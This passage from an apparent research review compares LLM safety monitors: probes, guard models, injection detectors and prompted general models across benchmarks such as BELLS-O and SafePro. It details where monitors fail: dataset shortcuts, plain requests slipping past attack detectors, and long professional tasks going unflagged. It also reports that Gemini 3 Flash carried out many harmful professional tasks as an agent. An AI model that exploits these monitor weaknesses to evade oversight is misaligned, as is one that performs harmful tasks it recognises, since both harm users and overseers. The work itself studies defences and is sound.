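Single-class datasets help explain the gap. Of the 17 datasets Fomin tested after merging two similar ones, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Any feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also predicts the label. The Enron dataset, for example, consists of harmless office emails. A probe trained on some Enron emails classified 99.2% of the others correctly. When Fomin withheld the whole dataset from training, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails. Most of the other emails in the training data contained attacks, so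 the probe may have learned to treat the layout of an email as a sign of an attack.

Datasets with both classes had the same problem. On one with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. A mixed dataset can have its own shortcuts, such as a phrase common in its attacks, and its creators may also have used different criteria to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

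To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features that are easier to interpret. If w_j is the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on all the data, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset *i* is missing, the feature's retention is

r_j = min_i [w_j^(−i) / w_j]

A feature with a weight of 0.80 on the full data and 0.02 without one dataset has a retention of at most 0.025, meaning that nearly all of its weight depended on that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 among the top 50 for Gemma-3-27B. The share for Llama depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

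Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its AUC by only 0.001, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these particular shortcuts cause the gap. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the autoencoder features 96.6% of the time, so information about the source is spread widely through the activations. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their sources also failed to close the gap, with the best raising accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

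The pooled AUC may somewhat overstate the problem. It compares a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another, and the best threshold varied widely between probes. Two probes could each rank their own prompts well and still produce a poor pooled AUC if one gave higher scores overall.

Forgetting can't explain any of the gap, because Fomin never changed the language models' weights. Llama-3.1-8B even did part of the task better when prompted as a classifier, without a probe. It caught 85.8% of plain harmful requests and flagged 4.4% of harmless prompts, while the probe caught 69.7% of harmful requests from datasets it hadn't seen and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. The model could recognise many of these requests, but the probe had learned to rely on other features. The probe was far better at detecting injections hidden in documents and emails, catching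 66.7% of them while the prompted model caught 7.1%.

### Public benchmarks and newly written prompts

Released guard models are harder to test in this way because their developers rarely publish a full list of training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) therefore tested them on both prompts from public datasets, which the developers might have used, and 145 prompts written for the study. Most of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional context, such as research or corporate security.

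Young tested ten guard models and reported accuracy on both public and new prompts for nine of them. All nine were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 percentage points. Young concludes that public benchmarks are misleading and that buyers should judge a guard by how well it generalises.

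The two sets also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful, whereas the public set has many harmless prompts. The exact numbers are uncertain because the sources Young lists add up to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, while the stated totals are 1,445 and 510. The reported accuracies fit the smaller totals, which imply that the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

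A monitor that allows everything would be right about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts (38.5%) and 10 of the 145 new ones (6.9%). Its accuracy would fall by about 32 points, although it is equally useless on both sets. A monitor that flags everything would appear to improve on new data, from 61.5% to 93.1%.

Recall would avoid this problem. Young doesn't report recall for each set, but the published figures are enough to calculate a range. Qwen3Guard-8B got 49 of the new prompts right, and at most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones. The same calculation for other guards gives the last two columns below.

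| Monitor | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Allows everything | 38.5% | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Its accuracy still fell by 26 points, almost entirely because the sets contain different shares of harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B, however, missed a much larger share of the harmful prompts in the new set, with recall falling by 40 points or more.

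It isn't clear that a guard should flag all of those prompts. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. A person who knew that the sender was lying would want to block this, but the text doesn't fit any category in a typical list of harms. Young wrote the prompts to be difficult and didn't test any general-purpose model on them. If the starting model, Qwen3-8B, also caught about a third, the result would be evidence that the prompts are hard rather than that safety training had weakened the model.

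Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap is not clear evidence of better understanding either. Young counts an answer as correct only if it contains a readable verdict. This guard correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, which leaves about 38% with no verdict that the software could read. In 11.1% of all cases, it replied like a chat assistant. Young suspects that these replies came from its earlier training as a general assistant, which would mean the guard had kept an ability that its developers would have preferred it not to use.

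Young also tried seven prompt templates on five of the guards. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, which Young takes as a sign that it understands harm and doesn't just match patterns. But Martin and Roger's monitors also handled a reworded prompt, and they still answered the wrong question when given a new one.

### Benchmark contamination

Benchmark contamination may explain Qwen3Guard's high public score. Contamination usually means that a model's training data included examples from the test, so the model can do well by remembering the answers. Young raises this possibility but says the results can't prove it, because a difference in style or difficulty could produce the same gap.

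Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect, as a benchmark score that is higher than the model's real ability would produce. To estimate the excess, they use a second benchmark of the same skill and a group of reference models that take both tests. The reference models show how scores on one test normally correspond to scores on the other. For a model M, the contamination is

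δ = S_D(M) − H(S_R(M))

where S_D(M) is the model's score on the original benchmark, S_R(M) is its score on the second one, and H converts a score on the second benchmark into the expected score on the original. In their illustration, a model gets 60% on the second benchmark. Reference models with that score usually get 37% on the original, but this one gets 72%, an excess of 35 points. Subtracting the two scores directly would have given only 12 points, because the second benchmark is easier.

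The choice of second benchmark determines what kind of contamination the test can find. If it contains rewordings of the original questions, an unexpectedly high score on the originals suggests that the model memorised their exact wording. If it contains new questions of the same kind, such a score can reveal that the model memorised particular examples. An unrelated benchmark of the same skill gives the weakest evidence, since scores on the two can differ for many reasons besides contamination. Young's new prompts are of this last type. Dekoninck and colleagues also used 20 reference models, and Young's nine guards are too few and too inconsistent to serve the same purpose. Llama Guard 3 1B, for instance, had the best accuracy on the new prompts, 51.0%, but only 60.9% on the public ones.

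In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2-2B with LoRA to detect jailbreaks. When they trained it on data from four sources and tested it on five others, its F1 score was 0.795. Its F1 on the same test was 0.997 when they trained it on a random mixture of all nine sources. That mixture probably included about 70% of the test prompts, so the higher score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new source.

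### Detectors built for a different job

Some of the largest drops in score involve detectors trained for a narrower task than the test measured. Three groups tested ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector, a fine-tuned version of the encoder DeBERTa with 184 million parameters. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector scored perfectly on the paper's own set of 50 prompts and zero on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of harmful and harmless requests. The paper attributes this to memorisation. The other two groups' results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the detector was trained for a narrower task than JBB-Behaviors measures.

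| Tested by | Mainly attempts to manipulate a model | Mainly plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Neves and colleagues | F1 1.000 | F1 0.000 |
| Majhi and colleagues | F1 0.721 | F1 0.004 |
| Fomin | Recall 73.6% (jailbreaks) | Recall 0.0% |

The detector was trained to detect attempts to override a model's instructions. A direct request for something dangerous isn't such an attempt, so "no injection" is the correct label for it. The detector may also have memorised some public attacks, but that isn't needed to explain a score of zero on requests that contain no injection. The training also didn't remove an ability to judge harm, because DeBERTa couldn't apply a harm policy beforehand.

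Neves and colleagues report zero as the detector's best F1 at any threshold, which can't be right because half of the 200 prompts in JBB-Behaviors are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.67. The detector's AUC of 0.600 is a better guide, and shows that the detector ranked harmful requests above harmless ones slightly more often than chance. Two general-purpose models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached F1 scores of 0.828 and 0.807 on the same prompts with instructions alone, so the set isn't unusually hard.

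The opposite mismatch might explain why Llama Guard 3 1B scored zero on all three of Majhi and colleagues' jailbreak tests. They argue that its 14 harm categories don't cover attempts to manipulate a model, so it was right to call these prompts safe. This is reasonable for their mixed test, where many prompts try to change a model's behaviour without naming a specific harm, but not for the test on new sources, which consists mostly of plain harmful requests of the kind Llama Guard was built to catch. The same guard caught 57.6% of harmful prompts in Young's study and 57% of prompts that violated medical ethics in Liu and colleagues' study. A recall of zero therefore looks more like a problem with the prompt format or with how the software read the answers, although Majhi and colleagues say they ruled out a reading error.

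A useless monitor can also get a high F1. Only 100 of the 3,296 prompts in the test on new sources are harmless. PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, flagged all 100 of them and still scored an F1 of 0.984 on that test.

### A self-harm detector moved from Reddit to chatbots

The problem also arises with a single, well-defined harm. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a self-harm detector, made up of the encoder BERT and a small classifier on top of it, on 40,000 Reddit posts. They labelled posts from a forum about suicide as self-harm and those from a forum for teenagers as harmless. They then tested the detector on 20,000 prompts and responses from their company's chatbot logs, labelled by five people.

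| | Reddit posts | Chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% |

The detector's false positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit, although Zhang and Ren describe it as almost unusable because of false refusals. Precision fell mainly because self-harm is rare in ordinary chatbot use. The percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 log entries involved it, and that the detector caught 32 of these and wrongly flagged 74 others. With its Reddit recall and false positive rate, its precision on the logs would have been even lower, at about 20%. Its main failure was low recall, since it missed 57 of the 89 entries.

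Each forum supplied only one label, as in Fomin's single-class datasets, so the detector could separate the two forums by their usual topics and tone without learning what self-harm is. To check whether writing style mattered, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false positive rate barely changed. This comes closer to testing the same meaning in a new form, but the paraphrases weren't always faithful. One published paraphrase omits a sentence about feeling alone, which may have been part of the evidence.

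The remedy was to add log entries that the detector had wrongly flagged to the training data as a third class, "neutral". Recall on the logs rose to 93.3% and precision to 82.2%, while accuracy on Reddit fell by only about half a point. The added entries were all harmless, so the detector's only examples of self-harm still came from Reddit. Perhaps the new examples stopped it from relying on features that distinguish one forum from the other. But after this training the logs were no longer a new source, so the improved scores don't show how well the detector would work on another company's chatbot.

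### Words that set off false alarms

A detector that has learned shortcuts can also flag too much. If certain words appear mostly in attacks, it may treat those words as evidence of an attack. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test set called NotInject to measure this. The set was built by comparing word frequencies in known prompt injections and in ordinary prompts, removing words that had no real connection with attacks, and having a language model write harmless prompts around the rest. All 339 prompts in the set are harmless, so any flag is a false positive. They are divided equally between prompts with one, two and three trigger words.

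Current guard models make few such mistakes, but the number tends to grow with the number of trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives these false positive rates:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |

IBM's Granite guard was the most affected. It raised false alarms on 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word (2 of 113) and 10.6% of prompts with three (12 of 113). Specialised injection detectors can be much worse at recognising harmless text in general. One from the company Deepset flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts in Fomin's collection.

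A guard can get a perfect score on NotInject without understanding context, because the set contains only harmless prompts and a guard that seldom flags anything will do well. ShieldGemma made no mistakes on it, but in Young's tests the two ShieldGemma models caught only 32% and 45% of harmful prompts. A fairer test pairs each harmless prompt with a harmful one that uses the same words. *CAPTURE* (2025) partly does this by generating both attacks and harmless prompts with trigger words for the same application, such as a chatbot about films.

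Researchers on hate speech developed this kind of test before guard models existed. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) argued that a high score on held-out data can overstate how well a classifier will generalise, because hate speech datasets have systematic gaps and biases that the held-out data shares. They interviewed people from civil society groups and reviewed earlier research, then wrote short test cases for 29 specific abilities. They found serious weaknesses in near state-of-the-art classifiers and in two commercial ones.

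Many of the cases contrast hateful text with acceptable text that uses similar words. For example, a classifier has to flag hateful uses of profanity but allow a reply that quotes hate speech to condemn it. A classifier that reacts only to words will get one or the other wrong. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them. Such tests show developers which distinction a monitor fails to make, which is more useful than a single lower score on a new dataset.

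### Poor generalisation without forgetting

If a monitor does worse on new data, after allowing for difficulty and the share of harmful text, it generalises poorly, but training didn't necessarily make it forget anything. Some classifiers in these studies had no general language understanding to lose. Majhi and colleagues trained one on weighted counts of words and phrases, without a pretrained language model. It caught 95.5% of jailbreaks from familiar sources but 27.0% of malicious prompts from new ones. A similar classifier confidently labelled 72% of the malicious prompts from new sources as harmless. Most of the words in those prompts had little weight because they hadn't appeared in the training data.

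The same paper contains a better test for forgetting. Majhi and colleagues trained Mamba-130M, a language model with about 130 million parameters, first on about 500,000 examples of hate speech, toxic comments and personal information, then on about 510,000 examples of jailbreaks and disguised text. They saved copies of the model during training and ran the same tests on them.

| Test | F1 after the first stage | F1 after jailbreak training |
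|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.628 | 0.301 |
| Hate speech | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| Personal information | 0.985 | 0.980 |

The test data stayed the same, so the change in training must have caused the drop on toxic comments. A higher threshold might have recovered some of the lost F1, because the final model still caught 89% of toxic comments, but only 18% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Majhi and colleagues don't report AUC for this test. Without the earlier copy for comparison, the F1 of 0.301 could have been blamed on the difficulty of the task, since even their best classifier reached only 0.674 on toxic comments.

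## Specialised guard models compared with general-purpose models

A company that needs a monitor can use a specialised guard model or prompt a general-purpose model. Several benchmarks published since 2025 compare the two. They give little direct evidence of what fine-tuning destroys, because they seldom compare a guard model with the model it was fine-tuned from. But they do test whether large general models do best where the harm is varied or unfamiliar, which we would expect if monitoring depends on general understanding.

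### BELLS and the argument for general capability

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark with 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, plus more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. The harmful prompts are divided equally among 11 categories. They compared five products sold or published as safeguards with six general models, which were given a short prompt asking only whether a text was harmful or benign. They also ran Llama Guard 4 on the direct prompts.

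Two column headings in the paper's main results seem to be swapped, because the "adversarial" figures match the category results for direct prompts. The table below corrects this. The false positive rate covers only ordinary harmless prompts.

| System | What it is | Direct harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
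| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial product | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Attack detector | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Attack detector | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

All six general models caught every direct prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Llama Guard 4 caught 70% of them, and LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none. Llama Guard 4 caught an average of about 63% across all 11 categories, less than any general model.

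The general models did badly in one category, requests for expert advice. They caught between 3% and 30% of these prompts, while Llama Guard 4 caught 47% and Lakera Guard 43%. Each category has only 30 prompts, but this gap is too consistent to be noise. A model asked only whether a prompt is "harmful" may not flag a question that some policies reserve for a doctor or lawyer.

Mariaccia and colleagues argue that misuse detection is a general task. People can ask a chatbot for almost anything, so a monitor has to recognise kinds of harm that nobody listed in advance. A system trained on known attacks learns to flag prompts that look like them, but misses the same request when it is asked plainly or in an unfamiliar encoding. General models handled both with a one-line prompt. The researchers call this a "bitter lesson", after the observation that general methods with more computing power tend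 to overtake specialised ones.

The evidence for the argument is narrower than it appears from the table. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were built to detect attacks on a model, not plain harmful questions. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter must handle every kind of misuse. That is a good reason not to rely on these products alone, but it doesn't show that training damaged them. NeMo, the best of the five products, is a prompted general model. Only Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4 are specialised systems meant to recognise harmful content.

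Mariaccia and colleagues object to monitors that start with too little general ability, not to fine-tuning itself. They recommend looking into Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are general language models fine-tuned on examples generated from written rules.

### BELLS-O

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, includes much stronger guard models and measures detection, false positives, delay and cost. Its ICML conference abstract covers 28 systems from 17 providers, and the current version of the paper covers 33 systems. Every general model received the same short prompt, and each guard model received input in its usual format. The main test has 1,100 clearly harmful and 300 clearly harmless requests.

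| Monitor | Kind | Harmful requests caught | False positive rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B | General model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 64.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
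| ShieldGemma-2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The differences between the top three are not statistically significant. Performance varies far more within each kind of model than between the best specialised model and the best general-purpose one, so whether a monitor is specialised or general-purpose is a poor predictor of how well it will do. Llama Guard 4 was weak in both benchmarks. BELLS reached a different conclusion largely because it didn't include guards such as Qwen3Guard.

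Qwen3Guard's high score doesn't seem to come from having seen the test prompts in training. Waibl and colleagues wrote 300 of the harmful prompts by hand, and Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of these, the highest share of any system. It caught 97.9% of the harmful prompts from existing datasets, about 7 points more. The gap was wider for some general models, including gpt-oss-120b (88.9% and 98.0%), but under 3 points for Ministral 3B.

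The five dedicated attack detectors, however, had a median false positive rate of 50.4% on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. The specialists led again on prompt injections. PIGuard, a small injection detector, caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and no general model caught more than 69.2%.

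In both cases, the monitors whose task matched the labels performed best. The jailbreak labels record whether the underlying request is harmful, which is what the general models were asked to judge. An attack detector that correctly flags a harmless request worded as a jailbreak is therefore marked wrong. On the injection test, the general models were still prompted to look for harm, although many injections ask for nothing harmful.

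Waibl and colleagues tested only one of the specialised content monitors on the jailbreak sets, Lakera Guard, which is built to detect jailbreaks as well as harmful content. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well Qwen3Guard handles disguised requests. The jailbreak results are evidence that general models outperform the five detectors tested, but not that they outperform guard models such as Qwen3Guard.

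*BELLS-O* qualifies the earlier paper. For plain requests in familiar categories, a guard with 8 billion parameters can match much larger general models. More capable models also weren't reliably better at detection. Ministral 14B caught 68.3% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 9.7%, while the 3-billion-parameter version caught 74.4% with a false positive rate of 29.3%. A stricter threshold for flagging prompts would also lower both rates, so the larger model may understand the prompts just as well or better.

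Cost depends heavily on how an operator runs the model. One pass through the 1,400 requests cost $0.69 with GPT-5.2 and $0.09 with gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3Guard cost $0.18 when it processed requests one at a time and $0.006 in large batches. The conference abstract put specialists at about a tenth of the cost of general models, but the current paper says that cost depends more on how the monitor is served than on which kind it is. The paper reports a clearer advantage for specialists in speed, with a median delay about one-fifth that of general models.

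### Harmful professional tasks

The same Qwen3Guard model that led *BELLS-O* almost completely failed on the longer, less obvious requests in *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026). *SafePro* contains 275 harmful tasks for AI agents doing professional work. Most are ordinary assignments with a harmful instruction added. In one, the agent is told to write a legal memo on a company's privacy violations and play down the risks so that the law firm keeps the client. The instructions are on average at least seven times as long as those in the earlier agent-safety datasets that Zhou and colleagues list.

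Qwen3Guard-8B caught 10.9% of these tasks, including none of the 31 in manufacturing. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, which received a policy written for the benchmark, caught 50.5%. Three general models did much better when asked to judge the same instructions:

| General model | Recall without category definitions | Recall with category definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.1% | 91.3% |
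| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0% | 91.6% |

The general models were selective in what they flagged. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the version of the prompt that had no definitions until each model flagged fewer than 4% of the original, harmless assignments. For the version with definitions, the published F1 and recall imply a precision of about 97 to 98%. The paper gives no false positive rate for the two guards, so their thresholds may have been much stricter.

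Qwen3Guard applies a built-in policy that may not cover much of what *SafePro* counts as unsafe, so its 10.9% result is a poor measure of how well it understands professional text. Differences in the definition of harm explain less of gpt-oss-safeguard's result, because its policy was similar to the definitions given to the general models and it still missed half of the tasks. But it is probably much smaller than those models, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test its starting model, gpt-oss-20b. It might have improved on gpt-oss-20b and still fallen far short of Claude Haiku.

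Unlike Qwen3Guard, Claude Haiku caught a larger share of the professional tasks (about 92%) than of the short, blatant requests in *BELLS-O* (64.6%). Neither benchmark therefore gives a general ranking of monitors. The two used different prompts, so the scores don't show that Haiku detects subtle harm more easily.

A model that can recognise harm may still cause it. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 73.1% of the tasks as unsafe when asked to judge them, but avoided unsafe behaviour on only 32.7% when it acted as the agent. Mariaccia and colleagues found the same inconsistency in chatbots. A separate monitoring step can therefore help even when the monitor is a copy of the model doing the work.

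### Where trained guards win

The strongest evidence for specialised training comes from a test in nine languages. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA adapted English safety examples to other cultures, translated them and removed any whose safety label changed in the process. NVIDIA used the resulting 386,661 samples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, then compared the fine-tuned model with other guards and with general models, which received the same classification prompt. The scores are F1 for harmful content, averaged over the languages.

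| Model | Parameters | F1, user prompts | F1, model responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard's final guard | 8 billion | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Its starting model | 8 billion | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| NVIDIA's earlier English-trained guard | 8 billion | 63.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 84.6 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 235 billion | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 67.5 | 57.8 |

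The final guard slightly outscored a general model about 50 times its size. It outscored its own starting model by more, 7 to 8 points, and size can't explain that difference.

Familiarity with the test can explain some of CultureGuard's lead, however, because the test set came from the same process and followed the same rules as the training data. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a general model's criteria for unsafe content may differ from the labelling guidelines. They didn't run the general models on any outside benchmark. On prompts from PolyGuardPrompts, a rival guard's benchmark, the rival scored 84.7 and CultureGuard's model 79.3. In *BELLS-O*, which is almost entirely in English, CultureGuard's model caught 87.6% of harmful requests, behind gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 but well ahead of Claude Haiku.

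The earlier English-trained guard is more informative about narrow training. According to Joshi and colleagues, it has the same underlying model as the new guard. Its F1 was nearly 14 points lower than the starting model's on user prompts but about the same on responses. If English training had destroyed the model's understanding of Hindi or Thai, its scores on responses should have fallen too. It may instead have become less likely to flag prompts in other languages, which a lower threshold could partly correct.

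Wider training data seems to have solved the problem. In a separate experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested guards on 17 languages. A guard trained on English and Hindi scored 79.1 on user prompts, and one trained on four languages scored 84.3. Training on twelve languages added only about one more point. The four-language guard had no training examples in most of the test languages, so what it learned about harm must have carried over to them.

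Training also helped in *BELLS-O*, where gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 89.0% of harmful requests and its starting model, gpt-oss-20b, caught 61.9%. The starting model gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the requests. Waibl and colleagues left those requests out of its score, so the missing verdicts don't directly explain the difference, but they suggest the model had trouble with the task's format. The probe described earlier also beat a prompted Kimi K3 on cyber misuse.

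### What laboratories deploy

Anthropic uses trained monitors in the two-stage system described earlier. Its *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing required, is more robust than its predecessor, and refuses fewer harmless requests.

These reasons apply here because the monitor checks every exchange and people try to get past it. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no human tester found a single method that reliably extracted detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A trained monitor suits this task because the forbidden subjects are fairly stable and the developer can generate many examples of them.

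Other laboratories reserve a slower model for difficult cases. OpenAI does this with its policy-reasoning model, and Google DeepMind did it with a prompted Gemini in its tests.

Neither BELLS nor *BELLS-O* includes Anthropic's classifiers, because outsiders can't run them separately. The public comparisons therefore leave out some of the most heavily developed trained monitors, and poor results for products on the market may not apply to these monitors.

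### Why these rankings do not isolate fine-tuning

Product rankings don't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of model size and starting model. This is hard to avoid because a monitor that screens all traffic has to be cheap to run, so developers usually build guards from small models, while the general models in the same ranking are often much larger. A guard may therefore rank lower only because it is smaller.

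When the smaller system does as well as or better than the larger one, the result is easier to interpret because extra size can't explain it. CultureGuard's guard performed about as well as a 405-billion-parameter model, so its training must have made up for a large size disadvantage on that test. But the result doesn't show that the guard kept all its other abilities.

Differences in instructions can also affect the results. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, ran some guards with their built-in policies. It gave gpt-oss-safeguard a detailed policy with exceptions and worked examples, but gave the ordinary gpt-oss models only a short instruction to decide whether a safety filter should block the text. This is reasonable for comparing products as people would use them, but a difference between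 gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard could come from the policy as easily as from the fine-tuning.

Even small changes like these can reorder a ranking. In *BELLS-O*, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmful. Counting it as safe would have lowered the guard's detection rate from 94.9% to 82.3% and moved it out of first place.

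Test makers can also favour one model by accident. GPT-4 produced the first labels for BELLS and then ranked first, although human reviewers checked the borderline and harmful prompts. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, Ministral 3B scored about 97% on a test that included prompts written by another Mistral model. After Waibl and colleagues paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other monitors' scores barely changed.

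### Conclusions that survive

An attack detector can't replace a monitor for harmful content, because it will miss dangerous questions that people ask plainly. For short, clear requests in familiar categories, the best small guards are as accurate as much larger general models and respond faster. *BELLS-O* supports this even on newly written prompts, but it excluded borderline cases, where operators may have more trouble.

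A high score on such requests does not predict how well a guard will handle long professional tasks or a different policy. An operator who needs to cover these has good reason to prefer a capable general model with written definitions, at least until a guard has passed a test on similar material. The *SafePro* results support that choice whether the guards failed because of their size, their policies or their training.

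Specialised training does not always destroy general understanding. CultureGuard's final guard improved on its starting model, while the earlier English-trained guard did worse on user prompts, so the effect seems to depend on the range of the training data. Qwen3Guard's 10.9% could reflect a serious loss of understanding, a narrow built-in policy, or a starting model that was never good at the task. Running Qwen3-8B on the same 275 tasks, with the policy that Zhou and colleagues wrote, would help to distinguish these explanations.

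## Measurements of what changes inside the model

Measurements inside a model can show whether fine-tuning has removed an ability or only hidden it. Qwen3Guard failed to flag most of the *SafePro* tasks, but its activations might still have differed between those tasks and harmless ones.

### Using a probe to find a hidden ability

Testers usually train a classifier, called a probe, on the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer. They train it on some harmful and harmless texts and test it on others. If the probe separates the new texts correctly, the information is present at that layer and the failure arises later in the model. Most testers use a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, because a more powerful classifier could learn to separate the texts on its own.

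The tester can also train a probe on the starting model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. Comparing its results with those of a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model gives more detail.

| Frozen probe | New probe | Likely state of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Present in its old form, so the output has changed |
| Fails | Works | Present in a different form |
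| Fails | Fails | Lost at this layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read |

A successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also rely on a shortcut, as Fomin's probes did when harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources.

### Early results from BERT

Researchers first used probes in this way on BERT, a small encoder with 12 layers. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and parsing sentences. They then trained new probes for eight kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and which words refer to the same thing.

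No probe's F1 fell by more than 2.9 points after fine-tuning. The probes scored 6 to 41 points lower on a BERT with random weights than on the original, so their scores depended on what BERT had learned. Other studies had found that models fine-tuned on such tasks often ignore grammar and match simple patterns. Merchant and colleagues concluded that the linguistic information was still available even if the models didn't use it to make predictions.

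Longer training can do much more damage. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) tested whether a probe could tell that two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. On the last layer of the original BERT, the probe was right 83.2% of the time. After BERT was trained on 1,000 pairs of questions to judge whether they meant the same, a new probe was right 80.2% of the time. After five passes through all 364,000 pairs, accuracy was 54.1%, close to guessing. Accuracy fell less in the seventh layer, from 75.9% to 63.3%.

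The number of training steps affected probe accuracy more than the variety of the examples did. When Mehrafarin and colleagues trained BERT for the same number of steps on small and large datasets, the probes' accuracy was similar. Further training on a dataset one hundredth the size did not restore the lost accuracy. A monitor trained for many steps may therefore lose information that a briefly trained one keeps.

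The result also depends on where the tester reads the activations. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) trained BERT to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In the upper layers, the swapped-words probe improved by 4.7 points when it read only the special token at the start of the sentence, but by 1.5 points when it read an average over all the tokens. Much of the apparent gain probably came from information moving to the first token. Similarly, if information moved away from the token a probe reads, the probe's score could fall even though the model had not lost the information.

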